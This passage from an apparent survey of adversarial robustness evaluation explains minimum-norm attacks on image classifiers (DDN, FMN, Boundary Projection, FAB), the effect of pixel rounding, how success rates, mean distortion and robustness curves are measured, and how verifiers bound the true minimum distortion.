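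PDPGD also handles norms for which ordinary gradients work badly. The L∞ norm depends only on the largest entry of the perturbation, so its gradient is zero for all the others. When Carlini and Wagner put this norm directly into their sum, the attack got stuck alternating between two entries, lowering one while the other grew. PDPGD applies the gradient step only to the loss. It then takes a proximal step, which considers all the entries at once and finds the perturbation that best balances a small norm against closeness to the result of the gradient step.

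### Adjusting a radius: DDN, FMN and APGD_min

Rony and colleagues removed the weight. Their attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), resembles PGD₂ with a budget that changes at every step. The gradient sets the direction of the perturbation, and a simple rule sets its length.

1. Start from the original image with a radius of ε = 1.
2. Move the image by a step of length α against the gradient of the loss.
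3. If the image before this step was misclassified, multiply ε by 1 − γ. Otherwise multiply it by 1 + γ.
4. Rescale the perturbation to length ε, then clip and round the pixel values.
5. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of iterations is over, and keep the least distorted misclassified image.

The standard γ is 0.05, and α decreases from 1 to 0.01 during the run. PGD₂ shortens a perturbation only if it is longer than ε, whereas DDN always sets the perturbation's length to ε.

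On the parabola, leaving out the rounding, DDN with 20 steps finds an error at a distance of 0.812, 4% above the minimum, on its sixth step. By then the direction is nearly right, and the image alternates between the two sides of the boundary for the remaining steps. One shrinking step and one growing step multiply the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the distance falls by only 0.25% every two steps and ends at 0.798. The fixed factors also limit short runs. In 20 steps the radius can grow to at most 2.65 and shrink to no less than 0.36, regardless of how far the image must move.

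Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, addressed both limits in their attack, FMN. Until it finds an error, it sets the radius with the linear distance formula:

ε = ‖r‖ + margin/‖g‖_dual,

where r is the current perturbation and g is the gradient of the margin. On the parabola under L2, the first radius is therefore 0.971, DeepFool's first step length. After the first error, FMN shrinks and grows the radius as DDN does, but by a factor that moves closer to 1 during the run, which damps the oscillation. It also never lets the radius exceed the best distance so far after a success.

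Other changes let FMN work with more norms: L1, L2, L∞ and L0, which counts the changed values. DDN rescales perturbations to an exact length, which makes it hard to search under norms that favour changing only a few pixel values. FMN instead projects onto the ball, which leaves shorter perturbations unchanged. It also uses the margin as its loss, where DDN uses cross-entropy. *HO-FMN* (2024), a version with automatically tuned settings, starts with an infinite radius so that the search is unconstrained in its first steps.

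The same idea can turn a fixed-budget attack into one that seeks the least distortion. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues used it to build APGD_min from APGD, the version of PGD that chooses its own step sizes. APGD_min takes its first radius from the linear formula, then shrinks it towards the best distance after a success and expands it after a failure, changing the step size in proportion. At its checkpoints, it halves the step size and restarts from the best adversarial example so far. For L2 and L∞, the rest of APGD stays the same. A single run returns a distance for each image, whereas APGD has to run again for every budget.

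Scionis and colleagues build their 2026 evaluations from a pool of attacks that includes DDN, FMN, ALMA and PDPGD but not the Carlini–Wagner attack.

### Moving along the boundary: Boundary Projection

DDN and the penalty attacks repeatedly cross the boundary, and many of their steps mostly undo the previous one. *Walking on the Edge* introduced Boundary Projection (BP) to avoid this. BP first reaches the misclassified region quickly, with little constraint on distortion, and then moves along the boundary towards the original.

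In the first stage, BP takes steps of length αγ against the gradient until the classifier makes an error. The standard α is 2, and γ rises steadily from 0.7 towards 1. On ImageNet, this stage took an average of 3 of the 20 iterations.

For the second stage, let y be the current image, r = y − x its perturbation, and ĝ the gradient of the loss at y, scaled to length 1. Let a = r·ĝ, the component of r along the gradient. The plane through y perpendicular to ĝ is tangent to the surface on which the loss has its current value. Small movements within this plane hardly change the loss, so the attack can use such movements to reduce distortion.

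If the classifier gets y wrong, BP aims for a smaller distortion, ε = γ‖r‖₂. It finds the point of the tangent plane nearest to the original,

v = x + aĝ,

and moves to

y_new = v + √(ε² − a²) · (y − v)/‖y − v‖₂.

This is the point on the line from v to y with distortion ε. If |a| is at least ε, no point of the plane has distortion below ε, and BP moves to v.

If the classifier gets y right, BP allows a larger distortion, ε = ‖r‖₂/γ, and moves straight against the gradient until it reaches it:

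y_new = y − (a + √(ε² − ‖r‖₂² + a²))ĝ.

As γ approaches 1, the target distortion gets closer to the current one and the movements get smaller. *Walking on the Edge* describes BP as the counterpart of PGD₂, since BP lowers the distortion while holding the loss roughly constant and PGD₂ lowers the loss while holding the distortion constant.

If the first stage uses very small steps on the parabola, it crosses the boundary near (0.777, 0.473), at a distance of 0.861. With γ = 0.7, the target distortion is 0.603, but the nearest point of the tangent plane is 0.821 from the original, so BP moves there, to (0.596, 0.664). The next step goes to (0.487, 0.746), at a distance of 0.809. These two steps correct most of the error in direction.

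If BP continues in this way, the distance settles at about 0.808, 3% above the minimum. The perturbation then points in the right direction, but the image lies slightly beyond the boundary because the parabola curves away from the tangent plane. Each tangent step lowers the score a little, and nothing in the step raises the score back to zero. A binary search towards the original would shorten the perturbation to 0.784. Where a network's boundary curves the other way, a tangent step can take the image back into the true class's region, and BP then uses its outward step.

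### Projecting the original: FAB

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, started from DeepFool instead. Their attack, FAB, uses the same linear estimate of the nearest boundary but projects two points onto it, the current image and the original. The projection of the current image, p, is DeepFool's next point. The projection of the original, q, is the closest point to the original on the estimated boundary. FAB moves to a mixture of the two:

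x_new = (1 − α)p + αq.

If the current image is at distance s from the estimated boundary and the original is at distance s₀, then α = s/(s + s₀), capped at a fixed maximum. The linear estimate is most reliable near the current image, so when that image is close to the boundary, FAB gives q little weight and stays near the current image. The attack also overshoots the boundary slightly, as DeepFool does.

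Whenever the new image is misclassified, FAB takes a backward step, which shortens the perturbation by 10%, and continues from there. At the end, it searches along the line to the original image for three steps to remove any excess distortion.

On the parabola, the first step is the same as DeepFool's, because the current image is still the original. Ignoring the overshoot, it ends at a distance of 0.971. The backward step takes the image to (0.857, 0.271), which the classifier again labels correctly. The next mixture gives q a weight of 0.064 and causes an error at a distance of 0.928, and the one after that causes an error at 0.914. The image gradually moves towards the nearest boundary point.

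FAB has no step size or penalty weight to tune, and multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change its result. It also includes the pixel limits in each projection, while DeepFool projects first and clips afterwards. Each projection can be computed by sorting the pixel values, which takes little time compared with a pass through a large network. FAB starts additional runs from random points whose distance from the original image is half the smallest distance found so far.

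### Rounding to real pixel values

All these methods treat a pixel value as any number between 0 and 1, but an 8-bit image allows only multiples of 1/255, so rounding moves each value by up to half a step. This makes little difference for large perturbations. FGSM with a change of 0.1, for example, shifts each value by about 25 steps, and Carlini and Wagner note that rounding rarely affects its success.

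At the distortions that target-optimality attacks reach, the effect can be larger than the perturbation. Suppose the rounding error of each value is random and equally likely to lie anywhere within half a step of zero. Its average square is then Δ²/12, where Δ = 1/255. For an image with n values and a perturbation of L2 norm ρ, *Walking on the Edge* derives an expected squared distortion after rounding of

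ρ² + nΔ²/12.

The square root of the second term is about 0.03 for an MNIST digit, 0.06 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.59 for an input to Inception v3. With 20 gradients and no rounding, BP's perturbations on ImageNet averaged only 0.20.

But the formula fails for such small perturbations. If an L2 norm of 0.20 is spread over all 268,203 values, a typical value changes by only a tenth of a step, and rounding restores the original value. An attack that rounds after every iteration can waste an iteration this way. *Walking on the Edge* calculates that a random update with a norm below 0.1 almost always disappears at this image size.

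Attacks can round once at the end, round at every step, or, like BP, choose their steps so that rounding does less harm. When the image is misclassified, BP searches for the step length that gives the intended distortion after rounding. When it is correctly classified, BP makes the step at least 0.1 long so that rounding won't cancel it. The table gives BP's mean L2 distortion on ImageNet, measured on the rounded images. The attack succeeded on all images, to two decimal places, in every case.

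| When BP rounds | 20 gradients | 100 gradients |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 1.44 | 1.43 |
| At every step | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| At every step, with adjusted step lengths | 0.35 | 0.28 |

With 20 gradients, rounding only at the end gives four times the distortion of the full method, and more iterations barely help. Presumably many of the least distorted images lie so close to the boundary that rounding takes them back across it, which leaves only the more distorted ones. When BP rounds at every step, later steps can correct the errors this introduces.

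DDN also rounds at every step. Carlini and Wagner round at the end and, if the image is no longer adversarial enough, repair it by changing one pixel value at a time. This repair never failed in their tests. On ImageNet, they could make Inception v3 misclassify some images by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value.

An experiment with a different constraint supports the same conclusion. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limited how far three L1 attacks, including FMN, could change any single pixel value. Enforcing the limit at every step preserved up to 88 percentage points more of the attacks' success than clipping the finished perturbation, because the attacks could then shift the change to other pixel values.

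## Success rates, mean distortion and the curve that joins them

Each family is usually measured by the quantity its attacks don't fix, which is the success rate when the distortion budget is fixed and the distortion when success is required. These two measures can't be compared directly. Croce and Hein, for example, report the average distortion of their FAB attack but not of PGD, because PGD doesn't minimise distortion. A single curve contains both measures, and attacks from all three families can be placed on it.

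### Success probability and mean distortion

Suppose a test set has N′ images, and the classifier gets N of them right before any attack. Zhang and colleagues evaluate attacks on those N images only. If an attack succeeds on N_suc of them, its success probability is

P_suc = N_suc/N.

Let D(x) be the distortion of the adversarial example that the attack finds for image x. The mean distortion is

D̄ = (1/N_suc) Σ D(x),

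where the sum runs over the successes. Zhang and colleagues first define D̄ as the expected distortion over all images, which works if the attack never fails. Their experiments include attacks that do fail, and there they average over successes alone, on the grounds that distortion makes no sense for a failure. This makes D̄ a conditional mean, the average distortion given that the attack succeeded. The two averages are equal only when P_suc = 1.

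Papers also differ in which images they count. *AttackBench* divides by the whole test set and treats an image the classifier already misclassifies as a success with zero distortion. If a classifier classifies 90% of images correctly and an attack succeeds on half of those, the success rate is 50% by Zhang and colleagues' definition and 55% by AttackBench's. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides by the correctly classified images for untargeted attacks and by all images for targeted ones.

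### The operating characteristic and the robustness curve

Zhang and colleagues define the operating characteristic P(D) as the share of the N images on which the attack succeeds with a distortion of at most D. The curve starts at zero, rises by 1/N at the distortion of each successful attack, and reaches P_suc at the largest of these distortions.

Suppose an attack succeeds on five images with distortions of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 1.1 and 3.0. Three of the five are at or below 0.5, so P(0.5) = 0.6. The curve stays at 0.6 until D = 1.1, where it rises to 0.8, and it reaches 1 at D = 3.0.

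The robustness curve shows the same information from the defender's side, as the share of images that the classifier still gets right at budget ε. This share is 1 − P(ε) among the N images. Over the whole test set it is (N/N′)(1 − P(ε)), so the curve starts at the classifier's ordinary accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) introduced the name for the share of errors, which rises with ε. Scionis and colleagues, among others, plot the share of correct classifications, which falls.

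Each norm has its own curve. Göpfert and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier with two classes, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve sideways. This is because the L2 distance to the boundary, |f(x)|/‖w‖₂, and the L∞ distance, |f(x)|/‖w‖₁, have the same ratio for every image. With a curved boundary, the shape can change too. In their example, a set of points lies at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola, so the L2 curve jumps from 0 to 1 in one place, while the L∞ curve climbs in several steps.

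One run of a target-optimality attack gives the whole curve, because the attack returns a distance for every image. A target-distortion attack needs a separate run to find the success probability at each budget. For example, FGSM at ε = 0.1 gives nearly every image an L∞ distortion of 0.1, so its operating characteristic is a single jump. Across separate runs, the success probability can fall as ε rises, because a longer step can carry an image through a wrong class's region and back into the right one.

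*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, recommends plotting the success rate against the distortion budget, checking that success rises with the budget, and extending the plot until the attack succeeds on every image. An attacker allowed enough distortion can replace the image altogether, so a curve that levels off below 1 indicates a failing attack rather than a robust classifier.

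### Mean distortion as an area

If the attack succeeds on every image, the mean distortion equals the area above P(D) and below a height of 1. To see why, let dᵢ be the distortion for image i, and let 1[dᵢ > D] equal 1 when dᵢ is greater than D and 0 otherwise. As D increases from zero, this function is 1 until D reaches dᵢ and 0 from then on, so the area under it is dᵢ:

dᵢ = ∫₀^∞ 1[dᵢ > D] dD.

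Averaging both sides over the N images gives D̄ on the left. On the right, the average of 1[dᵢ > D] is the share of images with a distortion above D, which is 1 − P(D). Therefore

D̄ = ∫₀^∞ (1 − P(D)) dD.

In the five-image example, the gap above the curve is 1 up to D = 0.2, then 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and it closes at D = 3.0. The area is

1 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1.9 = 1.04,

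which matches the ordinary average, 5.2/5.

If the attack fails on some images, the curve never reaches 1 and the area is infinite. The conditional mean is then the area between the curve and its own final height, divided by that height:

D̄ = (1/P_suc) ∫₀^{D_max} (P_suc − P(D)) dD,

where D_max is the largest distortion among the successes. A failure lowers the ceiling, and the area that the missing image would have added disappears.

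### How failures lower the mean

Suppose a second attack finds the same distortions on the first four images but fails on the hardest one. Its mean is 2.2/4 = 0.55, about half of the first attack's 1.04, although it did no better on any image and worse on one. A third attack could find distortions of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.2 on the first four and also fail on the last. Its mean is 0.65, still lower than the first attack's, although it did worse on every image. The mean over successes is biased because attacks tend to fail on the images that need the most distortion.

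The same effect appears in the results of *Walking on the Edge*. The first two rows below show DDN, which adjusts its radius at every step, on an MNIST network trained with adversarial examples from DDN. The last two show the Carlini–Wagner attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with 100 iterations either split between five penalty weights or all used for one.

| Attack | Iterations | P_suc | D̄ | Success within a fixed distortion |
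|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, MNIST | 20 | 0.29 | 1.68 | P(2) = 0.20 |
| DDN, MNIST | 100 | 1.00 | 2.38 | P(2) = 0.32 |
| Carlini–Wagner, CIFAR-10 | 5 × 20 | 0.99 | 0.56 | P(0.7) = 0.81 |
| Carlini–Wagner, CIFAR-10 | 1 × 100 | 0.87 | 0.38 | P(0.7) = 0.76 |

When DDN runs for 100 steps instead of 20, its success rate rises from 29% to 100% and its P(2) improves, but its mean distortion gets worse. The mean counts only successful attacks, and DDN's radius can't exceed about 2.65 in 20 steps, so the shorter run's mean leaves out images that need more distortion. If the longer run's mean distortion on the 29% was no higher than the shorter run's, its mean on the other 71% was at least 2.67.

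In the Carlini–Wagner rows, the single weight lowers the mean distortion by about a third, but it also lowers P(0.7). Someone who wanted errors within a distortion of 0.7 would do better with the version that has the higher mean.

Reporting P_suc next to D̄ alerts readers to the bias but doesn't correct it. Carlini and Wagner report both and state that their means cover only successful attacks. In one of their ImageNet tests, FGSM's mean comes from the 2% of attacks that succeeded. In tests where FGSM never succeeded, its mean is undefined.

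Stopping the area at a fixed distortion ε₀ keeps the failures in the average. The area above P(D) from 0 to ε₀ is the average of min(dᵢ, ε₀), with each failure counted as ε₀. With ε₀ = 4, the three attacks in the example get 1.04, 1.24 and 1.32, which is the right order. ε₀ determines how heavily a failure counts. With ε₀ = 3, the second attack ties with the first, because failing on the last image then counts the same as succeeding at 3.0. AttackBench bases its optimality score on an area of this kind.

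### What the median reports

The median distortion, where P(D) reaches one half, is 0.5 in the example. If failures count as infinite distortions, the second attack also has a median of 0.5 and the third has 0.6, so failing on an image does not lower either median. The median stays finite as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the images. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) plots the median against the number of queries and draws no line for an attack that succeeds on fewer than half. A median over successes alone would have the same bias as the conditional mean and fall to 0.45 for the second attack.

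But the median doesn't measure how well the attack does on the harder half of the images. It stays at 0.5 if the last distortion rises from 3.0 to 30, or if the attack fails on that image. The mean is too sensitive to that same image, which contributes 0.6 of the 1.04.

### What a single budget leaves out

A success rate at one budget gives the height of the curve at one point. At ε = 0.5, an image that needs a distortion of 0.51 and one that needs 3.0 both count as robust. The choice of ε matters most when two classifiers' curves cross, because it then determines which classifier looks more robust.

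Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, show this with published CIFAR-10 models. At an L∞ budget of 1/255, a network with adversarial training made errors on 38% of images, and one trained with a different robust loss made errors on 43%. At 4/255 the adversarially trained network did worse, with 68% against 57%, and at 8/255 the figures were 92% and 73%. All three budgets are within the range that researchers normally use. Risse and colleagues also prove that for any two non-overlapping sets of budgets, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second. They surveyed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, and found that 12 reported results for only one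 budget.

Testing at a single budget can also overrate a defence tuned to that budget. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of some models changed slope at about the budget used in training. A training method that moves the decision boundary just past that budget scores well there but gives little protection at larger budgets.

Median distortion and success rate can rank the same two classifiers differently. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, I-FGSM needed a median L∞ distortion of 0.018 against a CIFAR-10 defence that averages predictions over random noise, and 0.016 against a defence with certified training. By that measure, the first defence is slightly more robust. At the standard budget of 8/255, about 0.031, the first had an accuracy of 23.5% and the second 34.3%, so their curves must cross between the medians and this budget.

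The rankings of newer defences also change with the budget. Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank 20 CIFAR-10 defences at a range of L2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places.

### Putting fixed-budget attacks on the curve

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues proposed a protocol for comparing the families. They run a target-distortion attack on the whole test set several times, each with a different budget. The attack counts as successful on an image if any run succeeds, and the image's distortion is the smallest among the successful runs. They then compute P_suc, D̄ and P(D) as for any other attack.

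The result depends on which budgets the tester tries. Suppose a perfect target-distortion attack always uses its full budget, and the tester runs it on the five images at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. The first three images get a distortion of 0.5, the fourth gets 2 and the fifth gets 4. The mean is 1.5, which is 44% above the true 1.04, even though the attack succeeded whenever success was possible. The curve is exact at the four budgets, but it can rise only there, so it is too low between some of them. Zhang and colleagues note that the curve for PGD₂ has such steps because they tried only a small set of budgets. *Walking on the Edge* adds that this approach finds the best budget for a given image only by luck.

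The total computation is the number of budgets times the computation for one run, so five budgets with 20 iterations each take 100 gradients per image. *Walking on the Edge* lists the Carlini–Wagner attack as 5 × 20 but PGD₂ as 20 or 100. The PGD₂ figures appear to leave out the repeated runs, which would understate its computation.

Searching for a separate budget for each image is more precise. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommended doing this with a binary search in February 2019. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* used such a search later that year, and *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* did so in 2023. AttackBench also has a version.

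1. Start with a budget of 1 for L2 or 1/255 for L∞.
2. Run the attack. If it fails, double the budget, and if it succeeds, halve it.
3. Once there is a failure at one budget and a success at a larger one, try the midpoint and keep halving the interval.
4. Stop after ten runs and keep the smallest distortion that caused an error.

For the image whose minimum is 1.1, the search fails at a budget of 1, succeeds at 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125, fails at 1.0625, and ends with a distortion of about 1.102. Over the five images, the perfect attack's mean distortion becomes 1.041. Ten evenly spaced budgets from 0.3 to 3.0, shared by all images, would take the same number of runs and give a mean of 1.14.

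Real attacks sometimes miss an error that exists, and this hurts the search more than the 2019 protocol. If the attack wrongly fails at a budget of 1 on the image that needs only 0.2, the search moves up and never tries a smaller budget, so its answer will be above 1. With a fixed list of budgets, the attack is still run at 0.5 and could succeed there. The search also splits the available computation between its runs. AttackBench allows 2,000 queries per image, which leaves 200 for each of the ten runs, or 100 ordinary gradient steps. More search steps would narrow the interval but make each run weaker.

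Software can be an obstacle too. Of the six attack libraries AttackBench compares, only AdvLib lets a target-distortion attack use a different budget for each image. For AutoAttack, Scionis and colleagues use the same list of budgets for every image but choose the list separately for each model. They first estimate the distances with other attacks, then place nine budgets at percentiles of those distances so that the budgets fall where the curve is changing. They add the standard budget and draw straight lines between the results. Attacks such as APGD_min avoid the problem by adjusting the budget within a single run.

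Converting in the other direction, from distortions to a success rate, takes no extra runs. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* finds the success rate of DeepFool or the Carlini–Wagner attack at a budget ε by counting every result with a distortion above ε as a failure.

### AttackBench's objections and the case for counting queries

AttackBench objects to both of the usual summaries, the success rate at one budget and the median, for three reasons. Neither allows a direct comparison between fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. Neither shows whether an attack that falls short would succeed at a larger budget, which would help to distinguish a weak attack or a programming error from a robust classifier. Neither shows how far an attack's results are from the best possible ones. A full curve that extends far enough answers the first two objections but not the third, because one attack's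 curve doesn't show what a better attack would find.

A fair comparison must also hold computation constant. DDN's results above changed completely between 20 and 100 steps, so a curve is hard to interpret without the number of steps used to produce it. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* therefore also plots accuracy against the number of iterations or queries at a fixed perturbation budget.

Iterations are a poor unit for measuring computation because the amount of computation per iteration varies. A DeepFool step can take far more passes through the network than a PGD step, and some attacks restart several times or search for a penalty weight internally. The number of passes can also differ between implementations of the same attack. AttackBench found versions of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack that compute the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes where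 one would do.

AttackBench instead wraps the model in a program that counts every forward and backward pass. After 2,000 queries the wrapper returns only correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack can't make further progress. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example found, because some attack programs return only their last image. None of this requires changes to the attack's code.

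Query counts don't depend on the computer, but an attack that makes fewer queries can still take longer to run. In *Walking on the Edge*, 100 iterations of five attacks took between 1.08 and 1.53 seconds per ImageNet image, so the number of gradients was a reasonable guide to running time. But in AttackBench's L2 tests on CIFAR-10, APGD averaged 775 forward and 755 backward passes and took 709 seconds, while DDN used 998 of each and took 278 seconds. AttackBench attributes a similar gap in its ImageNet tests to APGD's original code and to the added search over budgets.

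## What "optimal" can mean for an attack

An attack's curve shows the distortions it found, but not how much smaller they could have been. Judging that requires a standard, and "optimal" can refer to any of four. The first and strictest is the true minimum distortion d*. The second is that a point meets the first-order conditions, which can be tested using only the gradients at that point. The third is the attack's own best result, after which more steps no longer help. The fourth is the best result found by any attack in a pool.

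For a given image, the pool's best distance is the smallest that any of its attacks found, and it cannot be smaller than d*. An attack may stop improving while its distance is still above d*. On the parabola, for example, Boundary Projection settled at 0.808, although the minimum was 0.784.

### When a perpendicular perturbation is too long

For a minimal L2 perturbation, the first-order conditions require the altered image to lie on the decision boundary and the perturbation to be parallel to the boundary's normal there. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues call the second condition necessary and test DeepFool against it using the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the normal. Meeting this condition does not guarantee that the perturbation is minimal.

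Take the classifier f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − x₁ − x₂² again, without pixel limits, but start from (0, 0) instead of (0, 0.1). The boundary point at height t is (1 − t², t), and its squared distance from the original is

D²(t) = (1 − t²)² + t² = 1 − t² + t⁴.

The derivative, −2t + 4t³, is zero at t = 0 and t = ±1/√2. At t = 0, the boundary point is (1, 0), at a distance of 1. The gradient there is (−1, 0) and the perturbation is (1, 0), so they are parallel. But the other two solutions, (0.5, ±0.707), are closer, at a distance of √0.75 ≈ 0.866. The point (1, 0) therefore meets both conditions with 15% more distortion than necessary.

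The point (1, 0) isn't even a local minimum, since D² falls as t moves away from zero in either direction. The boundary there bends like a circle of radius 0.5, more sharply than the circle of radius 1 around the original, so both arms of the parabola pass inside the larger circle. If the original were at (0.6, 0), its distance to (1, 0) would be 0.4, and (1, 0) would be the nearest boundary point. The first-order conditions are therefore more informative for images close to the boundary.

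A test that included curvature would reject (1, 0), but it could not detect a closer point elsewhere on the boundary. From (0, 0.1), the local minimum on the lower arm passes such a test even though it is 0.947 away and d* is 0.784.

Several attacks would stay on the horizontal axis in this example, because the gradient points along the axis at every point on it, including the original. DeepFool therefore reaches (1, 0) in one step. PGD₂, DDN and the Carlini–Wagner attack also stay on the axis if they start exactly at the original, so none of them can find a distortion below 1. A small random displacement at the start would let an attack leave the axis if it ran for long enough.

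A low cosine also doesn't always mean that a perturbation is too long. The shortest perturbation need not be perpendicular to the boundary if the nearest misclassified image lies at a corner of a ReLU network's boundary, or has pixel values at 0 or 1 that can't move any further.

### Bounding the minimum from both sides

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on d*. A lower bound requires a proof that covers every image in a ball. If an attack finds an error at distance 0.12 and a verifier proves that there is none within 0.05, d* lies between those values.

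Tjeng and colleagues distinguish between complete and incomplete verifiers. Given enough time, a complete verifier either finds an error in the ball or proves that there is none. An incomplete verifier may leave the question open. Their own verifier is complete, and it turns the network into a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU receives an input x between l < 0 and u > 0 and has output y. The program adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and requires

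y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ ua and y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, these constraints force y = x, and if a = 0, they force y = 0. A solver can search the on/off combinations, discarding whole groups that cannot contain a better solution. Minimising L1 or L∞ distortion needs only a few more linear constraints, while L2 makes the objective quadratic.

Incomplete verifiers often relax such a program by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the problem much easier, but the constraints then also allow outputs that the real network can't produce. With l = −2, u = 3 and x = 0, the real output is 0, but a = 0.4 allows y to be as high as 1.2. If the relaxed network makes no error in a ball, neither does the real one. But the relaxed network may make errors that the real one doesn't, so the radius it certifies can be far below d*.

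Tjeng and colleagues measured this shortfall on small MNIST networks that had not been trained for verification. Averaged over 100 images, the best certified lower bound under L∞ was less than half the true minimum. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* found that PGD's upper bounds were 1.5 to 5 times the certified lower bounds on MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times on networks trained to be certifiable.

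Finding d* exactly is harder than checking a single budget. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) attributes this to the lack of a ball restricting the inputs, and could compute minimum L1 distortion only for smaller MNIST networks. In one of Tjeng and colleagues' tests, ignoring the ball when working out the range of each ReLU's input raised the average time per image from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

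Verification under other norms is still limited to small budgets. *FocusBranch* (2026) verifies robustness to changes of any size in a few pixels. It verified 99.8% of its test cases for three changed pixels and 86.6% for five, with a 30-minute limit per case for most networks.

### The hardness result and its assumptions

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) extended an earlier hardness result for ReLU networks to adversarial attacks. They proved that deciding whether any image within L∞ distance ε of the original has a different predicted class is NP-complete. The same holds for other Lp norms and for targeted attacks. Proving that no such image exists is coNP-complete.

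The theorem assumes that every input has a description of limited length and that different inputs are at least some fixed distance apart. Image files and ordinary computer numbers satisfy both conditions. An adversarial example is then short enough to write down and check quickly, which places the problem in NP.

The problem is hard because ReLU networks can compute logical formulas. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can combine many such clauses and change its prediction only if all of them are true. Finding an adversarial example for that network would solve 3SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether such a formula can be made true.

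This is a worst-case result, based on networks constructed for the proof, and Marro and Lombardi do not say how often such networks arise in practice. Even networks of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty. Two of Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST networks had the same 4,804 ReLUs, but one took an average of 3.5 seconds per image and the other 136. An average of 121 ReLUs could switch within the ball in the first network, compared with 546 in the second.

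### How close attacks come to exact results

Carlini and colleagues ran 90 exact searches, covering ten MNIST digits with nine wrong classes each. They repeated the searches on an adversarially trained network, where 81 finished under L∞. In those 81, the Carlini–Wagner attack's distortion averaged 0.211, and the true minimum averaged 0.193. Under L1, 64 searches finished, with averages of 6.44 for the attack and 6.36 for the true minimum.

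The searches that finished were mostly for cases with nearby errors. On the ordinary network under L∞, the attack's average distortion was 0.042 for the 38 that finished and 0.063 for all 90. Large gaps between the attack's results and the true minima also tended to occur on the same image. For one digit 9, the true minima were 21% to 47% better than the attack's results across target classes. In the most extreme cases, the gradient at first led away from the nearest error for most of the targets. Trying another target class on the same image is therefore not a fully independent check.

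Marro and Lombardi ran a much larger comparison under L∞ with a pool of seven attacks: FGSM, I-FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack, the Brendel–Bethge attack (which moves along the boundary) and uniform random noise. They used about 2,300 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and nine networks per dataset, covering three designs and three training methods. For each image, they compared the smallest successful distortion from the pool with the minimum computed by MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' program. The experiments took about 45,000 processor-core hours.

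The pool's distances were on average 4.09% above the minimum on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10. A straight line fitted to the attack distances and the true minimum distances explained more than 99% of the variance, so one could correct much of the excess. Leaving out FGSM and random noise made almost no difference to this fit. A faster set of attack settings did about as well, with average excesses of 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10.

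These are encouraging results for small networks. The largest had about 80,000 parameters, and the CIFAR-10 networks classified only 32% to 56% of images correctly. Marro and Lombardi also had to exclude the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases in which the exact solver didn't reach a proven optimum. If attacks do worse on those cases, the true averages are higher.

An attack whose distances are only slightly too large on average can still fail often at a fixed budget. If d* is 0.39 and an attack finds an error at 0.405, its distance is only 4% too high, but it fails at a budget of 0.4. Tjeng and colleagues' results for four MNIST networks of the same design, each trained for a different L∞ budget, show how large this effect can be. The last column gives the share of images on which PGD failed, among those that the network originally classified correctly but that had an adversarial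 example within the budget.

| Budget | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Share PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

PGD found nearly all the errors when d* was small, but its success rate dropped sharply as d* approached the budget. When d* is close to the budget, adversarial examples occupy only a small part of the ball, and few starting points lead to them. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network so that its errors lie just inside the budget, which would make it look robust to PGD when it isn't.

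Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, compared margins instead of distances. For 100 CIFAR-10 cases, they looked for the smallest margin, meaning the true class's lead over one other class, within an L∞ ball. At budgets of 0.01 and 0.03, PGD's values were on average 0.17 and 0.20 above the minimum. Their method, which runs a local solver on an exact description of each ReLU, came within 0.0005 and 0.003 of it. But they counted a PGD result only when it found an error, which happened in 21% and 42% of cases. If the averages cover only those cases, the gaps show that PGD could have found stronger errors, not that it failed to find an error where one existed. PGD took about 0.002 seconds per case, while many runs of the exact solver reached the limit of 2,500 seconds.

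### Scoring an attack against a pool

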